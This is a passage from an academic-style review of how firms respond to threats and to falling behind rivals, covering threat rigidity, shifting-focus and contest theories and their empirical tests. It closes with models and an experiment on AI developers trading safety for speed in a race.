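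Wiseman and Bromiley found the opposite of what the decline researchers had claimed. Shrinking firms had more uncertain incomes, the extra risk lowered their later performance, and poor performance made them shrink further. They described this as a trap in which firms take unprofitable risks that deepen their decline.

The result is only limited evidence against rigidity, for two reasons. First, the same study found that the further a firm's aspirations exceeded the performance it expected, the lower its risk. Audia and Greve therefore list the study as one of only two earlier ones with even suggestive evidence that firms below their aspiration level avoid risk. Shrinking and falling short of an aspiration seem to have had opposite effects on the same companies. Second, the study measures risk by how uncertain a firm's income is, and rigidity can make income uncertain as easily as gambling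 can. If the bus maker sticks to diesel while its customers try out electric buses, its income will become much harder to predict, although its managers have done nothing new.

### When a rival's product succeeds

Halinski and colleagues studied how managers who believe their company is in danger rate employees with new ideas. They distinguished incremental creativity, which adapts existing ideas, from radical creativity, which breaks with current practice. Threat rigidity should make these managers favor incremental creativity and penalize radical creativity.

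Their first study followed a North American technology company whose new flagship product had sold badly. In a survey, 186 of its 389 employees described their own creativity. About two months later, after the chief executive had admitted the poor sales, managers rated each employee's performance as low, medium or high. Two months after that, the company laid off about a third of its workforce. Incrementally creative employees received better ratings (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), radically creative ones received worse ratings (−0.22), and employees with better ratings were much more likely to keep their jobs.

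This fits the theory less closely than it first appears to. The simple correlation between radical creativity and surviving the layoffs was −0.01, so employees with radical ideas were not noticeably more likely to lose their jobs overall. Because every employee worked for the same troubled company, the study also cannot show that managers would have rated them differently in a good year.

Halinski and colleagues filled that gap with two experiments. They asked people with management experience, 410 in the first experiment and 565 in the second, to imagine working for a fast-growing technology company and to rate an employee from 1 to 5. The threat was the failure of the company's flagship product in the first experiment and a competitor's successful innovation in the second. The average ratings in the parts that dealt with radical ideas were as follows.

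| Scenario | Employee who follows procedures | Employee with radical ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own product succeeds | 4.17 | 4.19 | +0.02 |
| Own product fails | 3.64 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Rival's product fails | 4.05 | 3.95 | −0.10 |
| Rival's product succeeds | 3.88 | 3.67 | −0.21 |

When the company's own product failed, employees with radical ideas lost about 0.35 of a point more than employees who followed procedures. When a rival succeeded, the difference was only 0.11 of a point. Both effects were statistically significant, the second barely (p = 0.044). Managers also marked down the employee who followed procedures, and in both experiments that drop was larger than the additional penalty for radical ideas.

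Contrary to the other half of the prediction, a threat did not significantly improve the ratings of incrementally creative employees in either experiment. In a later analysis, Halinski and colleagues found borderline evidence that managers who cared little for creativity themselves preferred these employees, but they had not predicted this.

The second experiment is the closest of these studies to the case of a firm whose rival makes a breakthrough, and it supports the theory only weakly. The scenario told participants that the rival's success had left their company unstable and unpredictable. Real managers have to judge that for themselves, and some will conclude that their company is in no danger. A low rating for an imaginary employee also does not show what a company would do with the employee's idea. At most, the experiment suggests that people receive radical proposals slightly less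 favorably when their company is under threat. There may also be fewer such proposals at those times, since Amabile and Conti (1999), among others, have linked layoffs to a drop in employees' creativity.

### The links that researchers seldom test

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research that had followed the original paper, published more than forty years earlier. They found that the theory was popular but had developed little, and that studies often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. They asked researchers to identify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions, and to use better methods to follow its effects across levels and over time.

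The middle of the causal chain, where a threat restricts information and centralizes control, is a particular weakness. These steps set the theory apart from its competitors, but a study that records only the threat and the routine leaves them out. Halinski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test information overload, control or the conservation of resources, and they call for studies that do. A company that stops launching products after a bad year may have rigid managers, but its managers may instead be security-minded, or it may have run out of money.

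Some of this may be impossible to settle from outside the company. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, points out that restricted information processing is hard to observe, and concludes that no simple test will ever rule out either threat rigidity or the behavioral theory of the firm. That seems too pessimistic about control, because a company that moves decisions up to head office has to issue new approval rules, abolish committees or change who reports to whom, and outsiders can sometimes see these changes, including at AI developers. Changes in information processing are harder to see, but a researcher with access to a company could still count how many people a chief executive consulted before and after a threat.

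Researchers also disagree about how badly a firm must be doing before the theory applies. Audia and Greve note that most evidence of risk aversion below the aspiration level comes from organizations close to failure, whose finances were shrinking, so it is weak evidence about firms that have merely had a disappointing year. De Schryver objects to confining the theory to extreme losses, because Staw and colleagues meant it to cover any threat, and a firm in no danger of collapse can still feel threatened when it misses its aspirations. In March and Shapira's shifting-focus model, closeness to failure is the deciding factor.

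### Rigidity and caution

The theory that threats make firms rigid concerns how familiar an action is, and familiar actions can be dangerous. In the standard examples, threatened firms are cautious because the familiar course is to keep making the old product and the alternative is an expensive experiment. But a trawler captain who has always gone out in bad weather, and who goes out more often when the catch is poor, is behaving rigidly while taking more risk.

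A firm can also take a very large risk by committing more to its existing strategy. General Motors may have done this when its managers kept spending on factory automation as sales fell. De Schryver cites research by Lant and Hurley suggesting that this kind of escalation typically happens when a firm is only slightly below its aspiration level, because its managers still believe they can close the gap by carrying out the current strategy better.

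Lopes's security motive and threat rigidity predict different responses when a routine is dangerous. A manager who wants security has a reason to abandon the routine, while a rigid manager will keep it. A researcher who classifies every firm that keeps its routine as risk-averse will confuse the two.

Suppose a software company's routine is to release early and fix problems afterwards. It has grown quickly this way, and its managers have learned that they lose customers when they hesitate. Then a rival brings out a much better product. If the managers restrict the information they take in, they may stop reading the testers' reports, which are long and mostly about things that have never happened. If they centralize control, the head of testing may lose the power to delay a release. If they cut costs, testing is an easy target because it brings in no revenue. The response they know best is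 to release the next version sooner. Each of these changes makes the company more rigid and increases its safety risk.

By the same reasoning, a company that has long tested everything twice would keep doing so, which would protect its customers. The protection is incomplete, however, because under the theory, threatened firms also conserve resources, and a finance director looking for savings may question the need for a second test.

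## The view that distance from failure decides the response

In James March and Zur Shapira's shifting-focus model, a firm's response to a shortfall depends on whether its managers focus on the aspiration level or the survival point. Managers who focus on the aspiration level see the shortfall as a gap they can close and take more risk as it widens, while those who focus on survival see it as a step towards failure and take less. A bus maker with ten years of cash and one that will miss its next loan payment may therefore respond to the same rival in opposite ways.

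March and Shapira introduced the idea in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, drawing on Shapira's earlier interviews with managers about risk. Those managers worried more about how large a loss could be than about how likely it was. Prospect theory does little to account for this worry, because it treats bankruptcy as just a larger loss.

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum had already found, in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980), that many managers avoid risk when the possible losses include ruinous ones. They studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When none of the possible losses was ruinous, 71% were risk-seeking below their target, much as prospect theory predicts. They then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, and 64% of them switched to avoiding risk. This is good evidence that people can have both reactions, since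 the same managers reversed themselves. But about a third did not switch, so the threat of ruin does not make everyone cautious.

### Resources as a random walk

In a 1992 paper, *Variable risk preferences and the focus of attention*, March and Shapira put the model into mathematical form. A decision maker has a stock of resources, which changes by a random amount each period:

new resources = old resources + random draw

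A quantity that moves like this is called a random walk. The decision maker can choose the risk, which is how widely the possible draws are spread, but not whether the draw is good or bad. The walk stops at the survival point, where the resources run out. The aspiration level is higher and adapts to experience.

Suppose a firm has resources of 4 and an aspiration level of 20. Its managers can choose a safe plan or a bold plan. The draws under both plans follow a bell curve with an average of zero, but their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 2 under the safe plan and 10 under the bold plan.

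| Chance within one period | Safe plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Resources run out | 2.3% | 34% |
| Resources reach the aspiration level | Almost zero | 5.5% |

A manager who looks only at the top row will choose the safe plan and one who looks only at the bottom row will choose the bold plan, even if they agree on the odds and have the same general taste for risk.

The model's predictions depend on where attention stays as resources fall. If managers always watch the survival point, they take less and less risk. For example, a manager who will accept no more than a 2.3% chance of running out can choose a standard deviation of 5 when the firm has resources of 10, but only 2 when it has resources of 4. If managers always watch the aspiration level, they take more and more risk as they fall further below it, and the most when almost nothing is left. (They are cautious just above the aspiration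 level and become bolder again well above it.)

If a firm's attention shifts from its aspiration level to its survival point as performance declines, its risk-taking rises at first and then falls. Firms with a moderate shortfall would take the most risk, while those slightly short of their aspirations and those close to failure would be more cautious.

The random walk also implies that firms that gamble when they have few resources fail more often. A study that includes only surviving firms will therefore make firms near failure look more cautious than they were.

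### When attention shifts

The model makes a definite prediction about a particular firm only if it includes a rule for when the managers' attention shifts. March and Shapira considered several such rules. Audia and Greve proposed that managers watch whichever reference point is closer to the firm's current performance, because the consequences of reaching it are more prominent in their minds.

The two firms described earlier both aspire to a return of 7.2% and earn 4%. The firm with large reserves would fail only if its return fell to −10%, so its managers focus on the aspiration level, which is closer. The indebted firm would fail at 3%, so its managers focus on the survival point.

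Under this rule, attention shifts halfway between the two reference points. That midpoint is a return of −1.4% for the firm with large reserves and 5.1% for the indebted firm. If both firms' returns fell from 7% to 4%, the first firm would take more and more risk throughout the decline, while the second would do so only until its return reached 5.1% and would then take less. A study that averaged the two firms' responses might find that the decline had no effect on risk-taking.

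### Japanese shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested this using 178 annual observations of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They expected small firms to cut back on factory expansion as performance fell below the aspiration level, and large firms to expand more.

Their most sensitive measure was the value of each firm's machinery, which managers can buy and install quickly. At first they assumed that firms of every size reacted alike. Under that assumption, the coefficient on return on equity below the historical aspiration level was 0.242, with a standard error of 0.177, which is too imprecise to show an effect.

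They then let the slope depend on firm size, with the smallest firm at 0 and the largest at 1. The slope for the smallest firm was 0.744, and the coefficient on the product of performance and size was −3.414. The slope for the largest firm was therefore 0.744 − 3.414 = −2.670, so the earlier estimate had averaged opposite reactions by small and large firms. Both coefficients and their sum were significant at the 1% level.

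The model predicts the logarithm of machinery value, so its slopes can be converted to percentages. When a firm's return on equity is 10 percentage points below its aspiration level, the slopes imply the following differences in machinery value compared with the same firm at its aspiration level.

| Firm size | Employees | Slope below aspiration | Difference in machinery value |
|---|---|---|---|
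| Smallest in the sample | 538 | +0.744 | −7% |
| Where the reaction changes direction | About 1,600 | 0 | None |
| Average on the size scale | About 2,900 | −0.41 | +4% |
| Largest in the sample | 78,104 | −2.670 | +31% |

The 31% figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes from extending a straight line to one giant company, Mitsubishi. The change of direction matters more than the exact size of the effect. Return on assets gave the same pattern for machinery.

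The evidence that large firms take more risk after a shortfall was weaker when Audia and Greve used a broader measure of factory expansion that combined machinery, other fixed assets and the workforce. With return on equity, the slope for the largest firm was 1.295 − 2.566 = −1.271, which was significant at the 5% level. With return on assets, the slope was also negative but not significant (p = 0.18). Small firms expanded less after a shortfall, whichever measure of return was used. Audia and Greve concluded that large firms either took more risk or did not react.

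Falling behind other shipbuilders had no significant effect on either outcome. Managers seem to have compared their firm with its own past when they decided whether to expand. Audia and Greve suggest that shipyards differed so much that managers saw their own firm as unique, whereas radio stations are alike enough for comparisons to matter. Their result therefore applies to firms that fall below aspirations based on their own past performance. It provides no direct evidence that small firms take fewer risks, or large firms take more, when they fall behind rivals.

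They also confirmed that expansion was more dangerous for small firms. When small firms expanded, their debts rose and interest payments took a larger share of the cash they earned from sales, while large firms showed no significant change.

Audia and Greve's study is weakest in using firm size as a proxy for distance from failure without observing what managers were paying attention to. Among these 11 firms, size correlated at 0.77 with diversification and at 0.84 with the backlog of orders. The models control for both but allow only size to change a firm's response to a shortfall. A conglomerate might build a new dock in a bad year because its other divisions can pay for it or because it already has years of orders, regardless of what its managers are paying attention to.

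The sample also omits the firms that would be most useful to study. Audia and Greve identified 12 other builders of medium and large ships, many of them apparently family-controlled, but could not get their accounts. Two of the 12 failed during the period.

### Wanting to gamble and being able to

A small shipbuilder may stop expanding because its managers are cautious, or because they want to expand but a bank has refused them a loan. Audia and Greve controlled for the cash each firm generated, but this does not fully measure a firm's ability to borrow.

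*Motivation and Ability*, a paper in *Organization Science*, argues that a deeper shortfall makes managers want to take more risk but leaves them less able to, so firms take the most risk when the shortfall is moderate.

One of its experiments asked 200 people with management experience how much of a firm's money they would put into a risky project. Every firm had $300,000, but the aspiration level varied from $315,000 to $800,000, which gave shortfalls of $15,000, $100,000, $300,000 and $500,000. Participants put a larger share into the risky project as the shortfall grew. The difference in share between the $100,000 and $300,000 shortfalls was not statistically significant, but the share rose further at $500,000.

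Keeping the money constant is a good way to isolate the effect of the shortfall, but it also means that nobody in the experiment came closer to running out. The result therefore supports only the half of the shifting-focus model that concerns the aspiration level.

Another experiment with 200 people also varied the money. Each participant made decisions for two firms, one 10% below its aspiration level and one 50% below. The average shares they put into the risky project were as follows.

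| Money the firm had left | 10% below aspiration | 50% below aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 26% | 34% |
| $900,000 | 22% | 37% |

The larger shortfall raised risk-taking by 15 percentage points in the richer firms and by 8 in the poorer ones. The shipbuilder findings would lead us to expect a difference in this direction, although it was only borderline significant (p = 0.053). But people running the poorer firms still took more risk after a larger shortfall, whereas the small shipbuilders took less. Perhaps $180,000 did not feel close enough to failure to make people more cautious.

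In a third experiment, 289 people made decisions for five firms with shortfalls ranging from $50,000 to $585,000. The average share they put at risk rose with the shortfall up to $300,000 and then stayed roughly level. *Motivation and Ability* had proposed that the wish to take risks rises, levels off and then rises again, but this experiment showed no clear second rise. People whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger concern with avoiding bad outcomes risked 32% on average, compared with 38% for the rest, which fits Lopes's argument about security.

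To study what firms actually do, the paper used 3,926 observations of whether companies entered new foreign markets. The chance of entry rose as performance fell below the aspiration level, then dropped as the shortfall grew larger. The peak came at a larger shortfall in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. The predicted chances of entry were as follows, with the shortfall in the units of the study's performance measure.

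| Shortfall | Less concentrated industries | More concentrated industries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.22 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.52 | 4.1% | 18.2% |
| 0.82 | 0.1% | 11.9% |

The paper's explanation is that firms in concentrated industries have higher margins and more market power, so they can absorb a failed venture. As performance fell, their managers would stay focused on the aspiration level for longer and would have more money to do what they want. The difference in height between the two peaks was statistically significant, but the difference in position was borderline (p = 0.074).

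This evidence is suggestive, but the desire to take risks was measured in volunteers with imaginary firms, while the behavior was observed in real companies. Lost ability is the proposed explanation for the gap between the two. The same drop in market entry would occur if managers of real firms in deep trouble had become afraid of going under, a danger that is easier to ignore in an online experiment.

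Entering a foreign market costs money, so it cannot distinguish a manager who won't from one who can't. A gamble that costs nothing would do better. A firm with an empty bank account can still skip an inspection or ship a product before anyone has finished testing it. If managers near failure have lost only the means to take risks, they should take free gambles readily, and if they are watching the survival point, they should avoid any that could sink the firm. (This is part of what makes the safety records of airlines close to bankruptcy so interesting.)

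The kind of change also matters. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) distinguish changes that consume resources, such as buying a company, from changes that free them, as selling a division usually does. A firm that sells its largest division to pay its debts has made a drastic change, but its managers may have done it so that the firm would survive.

### Tiny firms that grow when they are failing

Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016), in *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, found that very small firms near failure were not the most cautious, although they should be if nearness to failure and scarce resources both discourage risk. The study followed 14,760 new Swedish professional services firms for up to eight years. Most had started with fewer than two employees.

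When these firms faced threats to their survival, their founders were more likely to try to grow the firm than to close it, especially as it got older. Founders of larger firms were less likely either to close or to seek growth when under threat. Among the shipbuilders, by contrast, the larger firms were the ones that expanded after a shortfall.

Some of the conflict probably arises because growth carries different risks in the two industries. A consultant who hires an assistant can reverse the decision far more easily than a shipbuilder who installs specialized machinery, so growing may not have been very risky for the consultants. Size is also a poor substitute for distance from failure when researchers compare industries. Most of the consulting firms began with one person, and even one that was large by their standards would be tiny next to the smallest shipbuilder in Audia and Greve's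 sample.

Focusing on the survival point makes managers cautious only if caution would keep the firm alive. Suppose the firm in the random walk has resources of 4 and must repay a debt of 6 at the end of the period. It needs a gain of at least 2 to survive. The safe plan gives it a 16% chance and the bold plan a 42% chance, so a manager who cares only about survival should choose the bold plan.

### Contestants who can see their rivals

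Unlike these studies, *The Liability of Leading* (2012), by Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira, examines decision makers who can see their rivals' positions when they choose. They are contestants in the Tournament of Champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Before the last question, the three contestants know one another's scores, and each secretly bets part of their own on answering correctly.

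In the first round of the tournament, the winners advance to the semi-finals, and so do the four highest-scoring losers. Boyle and Shapira studied 55 games from 11 tournaments between 1990 and 2001. According to the Huffington Post (2011), a loser who finished with $8,000 had an 80% chance of advancing, and one with $9,300 was almost certain to. Contestants confirmed in interviews that they knew these thresholds. Survival in this game means reaching the semi-finals, and the aspiration is to win.

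More than half of the leaders bet enough to protect first place, and 56% of those bets ended in elimination. In one game in 2001, the leader had $7,800 and her closest rival had $7,000. He could reach $14,000 by betting everything, so she bet $6,201 to finish with $14,001. He bet only $1,000, which would take him to $8,000. Both answered incorrectly, and he won with $6,000 to her $1,599. If she had bet the $200 she needed to reach $8,000, she would have won even with the wrong answer.

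The elimination rate overstates how foolish the leaders were, because it depends on how hard the questions turned out to be. Leaders who already had $9,300 or more are a better test, since they had almost nothing to gain by betting. Of these leaders, 43% still bet something, but that figure counts a bet of one dollar the same as a bet of thousands.

Boyle and Shapira concluded that leaders keep their attention on the aspiration level and take excessive risks as a result, while those behind them shift between the two reference points. This conflicts with the rule that people watch whichever point is closer, because leaders seem to focus on staying ahead whatever the distances. Their risk-taking also contradicts the usual expectation that those who are ahead play safe.

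The result may not carry over to companies, because a quiz contestant risks only their own place in the tournament and has no board or bank to answer to. The contestants were, however, among the best and most experienced players of the game. Boyle and Shapira (2006), in *The Perils of Betting to Win*, an earlier paper on the same tournament, found that very few of them chose the best strategic bet given their opponents' positions.

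### What would count against the model

The most serious objection to the shifting-focus model is that it can explain any response by a troubled firm. If the firm takes more risk, a supporter of the model can say its managers were focused on the aspiration level, and if it takes less, that they were focused on the survival point.

A defender of the model can easily reconcile it with conflicting earlier findings by making assumptions about how close the firms were to failure. Audia and Greve report that when performance fell, low performers took less risk in a study by Miller and Bromiley (1990), while firms in the lowest fifth took more in one by Gooding and colleagues (1996). Both results fit the model if the first group of firms was closer to failure. Miller and Chen (2004), who set out to test the model, found that falling performance increased risk-taking among low, medium and high performers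 alike. This result also fits if few of the low performers were in real danger.

The third experiment in *Motivation and Ability* has the same difficulty. The paper sorted participants by how the share they put at risk changed as the shortfall grew from slight to substantial.

| Change in risk-taking as the shortfall grew | Share of participants | What the paper inferred they were watching |
|---|---|---|
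| Up, then down | 33% | The aspiration level, then the survival point |
| Up throughout | 19% | The aspiration level |
| Down, then up | 15% | The survival point, then the aspiration level |
| Down throughout | 8% | The survival point |

The most common pattern is the one the model predicts when attention shifts on the way down, which is a point in its favor. But no pattern of choices could have counted against the model, because the paper inferred what people were watching from the risks they took, and this experiment left out the question about how worried they were about survival. The paper could describe even the down-then-up pattern, which March and Shapira had not discussed, in their terms as easily as the others.

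Among the people whose risk-taking had risen and then fallen, 54% increased it again when the shortfall reached $585,000, the level closest to failure, and only 35% reduced it further. This is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the view that distance from failure decides the response. If they had been focusing on the survival point, most of them should have become more cautious as they approached it.

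Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by controlling attention themselves, for instance by telling some participants to concentrate on the aspiration level and others on the survival point. If both groups then took the same risks, that would count against the model. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, set out to test whether the focus of attention affects risky choices as the model implies. However, researchers cannot learn from such an experiment which point the managers of a real company will watch when nobody directs their attention.

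For companies, researchers would need to fix both reference points before looking at what the managers did. They could estimate the survival point from a firm's cash, its monthly losses and the dates when its debts fall due. The estimate would be rough, especially for companies that depend on investors' money, as some AI developers do, because their survival point moves whenever investors change their minds about funding them. But even a rough estimate would let researchers predict approximately where risk-taking should start to fall.

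The model would be very hard to defend if firms with years of reserves and no other threat consistently took less risk as their shortfall grew, or if firms close to bankruptcy kept taking more risk when a cautious plan would clearly have saved them.

An even better test would change only the survival point. A parent company's promise to cover a subsidiary's debts if it gets into trouble comes closer to this than a loan, which protects against failure but also gives managers more money to take risks with. If managers near failure did not take more risks after such a promise, their closeness to failure was probably not what had held them back.

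## The view that trailing competitors gamble because it pays

In contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions for rank, a firm that trails its rivals takes risks because a gamble is its best chance of winning. On this account, managers know the odds, weigh them correctly and have no particular taste for risk. The way the contest rewards competitors is enough to explain their behavior, without assuming that they treat a shortfall as a loss, as in prospect theory, or shift their attention between two reference points, as in March and Shapira's model.

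Suppose a city will buy its buses from whichever of two makers scores higher in a trial, and the contract is worth $10 million in profit. One maker's bus has already scored 80. The other maker can refine its existing bus and be certain of scoring 75, or fit an untried motor and have a 30% chance of scoring 90 and a 70% chance of scoring 40.

| Choice | Average score | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
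|---|---|---|---|
| Refine the existing bus | 75 | 0% | $0 |
| Fit the untried motor | 55 | 30% | $3 million |

The untried motor lowers the bus's average score by 20 points, but it is still the better choice because a bus that scores 40 earns no less than one that scores 75. If the city divided the contract in proportion to the scores, the refined bus would earn about $4.8 million and the untried motor about $3.9 million on average, so the same managers would choose the refined bus.

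The gamble also has to cost less than it returns on average. If the motor cost $4 million to develop, the maker would lose $1 million on average by trying it, and managers who considered only the expected payoff would give up on the contract.

This calculation includes only the maker's own profit. If the motor might catch fire with passengers on board, the managers would count that risk only to the extent that they expected it to cost the company money. A gamble can therefore be profitable for the firm but bad for everyone else, even if the managers make no error.

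### When the leader plays safe

The leading bus maker in this example had already finished, but if both firms can still choose, the leader has the opposite interest. Suppose one firm is 4 points ahead with one round to go, and each firm can choose the safe or the bold plan from the random-walk example, whose results follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2 and 10. The trailing firm's chances of winning are as follows.

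| | Leader chooses the safe plan | Leader chooses the bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing firm chooses the safe plan | 8% | 35% |
| Trailing firm chooses the bold plan | 35% | 39% |

Whatever the other firm chooses, the trailing firm does better with the bold plan and the leader does better with the safe one.

Most technology races have no announced final round, so the same logic does not obviously apply to them. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race in which each player repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way of moving forward. He gave sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, showed that if two players can change how widely their relative position varies but not its average, patient players play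 safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

The model assumes that the payoff from being ahead or behind has an upper and a lower limit, and an example with hypothetical profits shows why this matters.

| Position | Two steps behind | One step behind | Level | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit ($ million) | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |

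A firm that is one step behind earns 10. If it accepts a coin flip that moves it one step up or down, it earns 50 or 0, an average of 25. The leader earns 90, and the same coin flip would give it 100 or 50, an average of 75. The flip raises the laggard's average earnings because the laggard is already near the minimum, so it can lose only 10 but could gain 40. The leader is near the maximum, so those amounts are reversed.

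The players need to be patient because an impatient firm looks mainly at this year's profit. If profit one step ahead were only 55 instead of 90, an impatient leader would accept the coin flip too, since the flip would still average 75. Anderson and Cabral also give a simple condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, and a dominant player emerges quickly.

A laggard may even accept worse odds to differ from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each of which must choose a type of ceramic to test. If both choose the same ceramic, both succeed or both fail and the gap stays the same, so the laggard can only catch up by choosing a different one.

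With the profits above, suppose the leader's ceramic has a 50% chance of working and the other has a 40% chance. A laggard that copies the leader stays one step behind and earns 10. If it tries the other ceramic, it has a 20% chance of drawing level and a 30% chance of falling two steps behind, and it earns 15 on average. Trying the other ceramic is therefore the better choice for the laggard, even though it widens the expected gap.

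Cabral's result holds only when the two paths are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it. He also warns that the assumption of two players is quite important, comparing the race to competitive sailing, where the leader can copy a single boat behind it but not several at once. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) models contests among several fund managers, in which every manager begins by taking the maximum risk, before anyone has fallen behind.

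A trailing firm can also leave the race. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a two-firm, two-stage model of innovation, the follower is more likely to choose a risky path than a safer one that takes the same effort on average, but it invests less than the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower with no chance of jumping ahead should drop out, even if its chance of winning the patent is almost as good as the leader's. Calculating managers who fall behind may therefore gamble or quit, depending on whether a gamble could put them ahead.

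### Just behind or far behind

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) tests this view in weightlifting, an unusually good setting because competitors must announce a weight before they try to lift it. Researchers can measure risk by the announced weight and performance by whether the lift succeeds, whereas the variance of results mixes the two.

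Genakos and Pagliero's data cover 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and only the best successful lift of each type counts. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble because success is worth more but less likely. Genakos and Pagliero compared the weights each athlete announced at different stages of the same competition, so the results don't simply reflect differences between strong and weak lifters.

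The weights athletes announced rose from first place to sixth and then fell. From about seventeenth place down, athletes took no more risk than when leading. In models that allow for the influence of earlier results on rank, an athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first, which is half the usual increase between two stages. Simpler estimates put the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 kg. Either way the extra risk is modest. Each additional kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg lowers it by roughly 2 points.

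Two patterns suggest the lifters were responding to the prizes. Among neighboring ranks, announced weights differed most between first and second place (0.40 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg), the cutoff for a medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above them was close and the rival below was far, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case, though these situations made up only 5% and 4% of the observations, respectively.

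The jump at the medal line doesn't rule out prospect theory, because an athlete in fourth place may regard a medal as the aspiration level and anything less as a loss. The decline after sixth place is harder for a simple version of that theory to explain. It resembles the rise and fall in the shifting-focus model, but a lifter in seventeenth place doesn't face the threat of bankruptcy that explains the fall in that model. Genakos and Pagliero attribute the decline to the shrinking chance of catching up further down the ranking and the small differences in reward there. The same could be true of firms. When a study finds that companies take the most risk after a moderate shortfall, the managers in the deepest trouble may have become afraid of failure, or they may have concluded that no gamble they could afford would let them catch up.

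Rivals behind a competitor may matter as much as those in front. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock car racing series, crashed more often when more competitors were in a position to overtake them in the standings. Of the sporting studies, this is the closest to safety risk, since a crash endangers other people. But crashes are a less direct measure of choice than an announced weight, because a driver can crash through somebody else's recklessness. The result doesn't fit the idea that only those who have fallen behind take risks, since a driver near the top of the standings with many rivals just below apparently drives harder to keep that place.

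The closest evidence on companies comes from *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997), which studied makers of computer disk drives. Firms that trailed the technological leader innovated more, and Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and firms entering or leaving the industry. Firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further back were more likely to exit. However, Lerner measured innovation, and firms can innovate without taking much risk.

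*Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* studied professional teams with clear incentives and found no support for the prediction that teams that are behind take more risk in the final stage because they have nothing to lose.

On balance, the field evidence suggests that risk-taking peaks among competitors who are behind but within reach of a prize. This differs from Anderson and Cabral's result, in which players who are far behind keep gambling. In their model, gambling doesn't reduce a player's expected progress on average, and the race never ends, so a trailing player always has time to get lucky. Weightlifters, however, get only six attempts, and companies have to pay for their experiments.

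### Trading safety for speed

An AI developer that skips a safety test takes a slightly different risk from the bus maker with the untried motor. The motor might not work, so it offers only a chance of getting ahead. Skipping the test is certain to save time, but the finished system might cause harm.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this trade in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A team's payoff when a rival wins safely depends on its enmity, which runs from 0, if the team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, if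 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team would get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. But it could cut its own safety to just under 0.5, win the race and get almost 0.5. The leader has to cut its safety in response. The undercutting stops only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2, because the trailing team would then get 0.1 whether or not it undercut the leader. The chance of disaster is then 80%, even though neither team has miscalculated.

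If the leader were 0.4 ahead, the same reasoning would let it keep a safety level of 0.8. A close race is therefore much more dangerous in this model than a lopsided one, because a close pursuer causes the leader to take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, and that it increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

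Later models in this line of work include the one in *The AGI race and existential risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) place this model among recent ones that show how uncertainty, information and strategic competition can create incentives for risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

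Such models show what players would do if they understood the game and wanted to win. They are not evidence that real people would do the same, so Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is useful.

### An AI race between two volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player with more steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

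Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, however, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

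Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held, as the average player chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of maximum risk from the second round on, and the choice between gambles did not predict Unsafe play.

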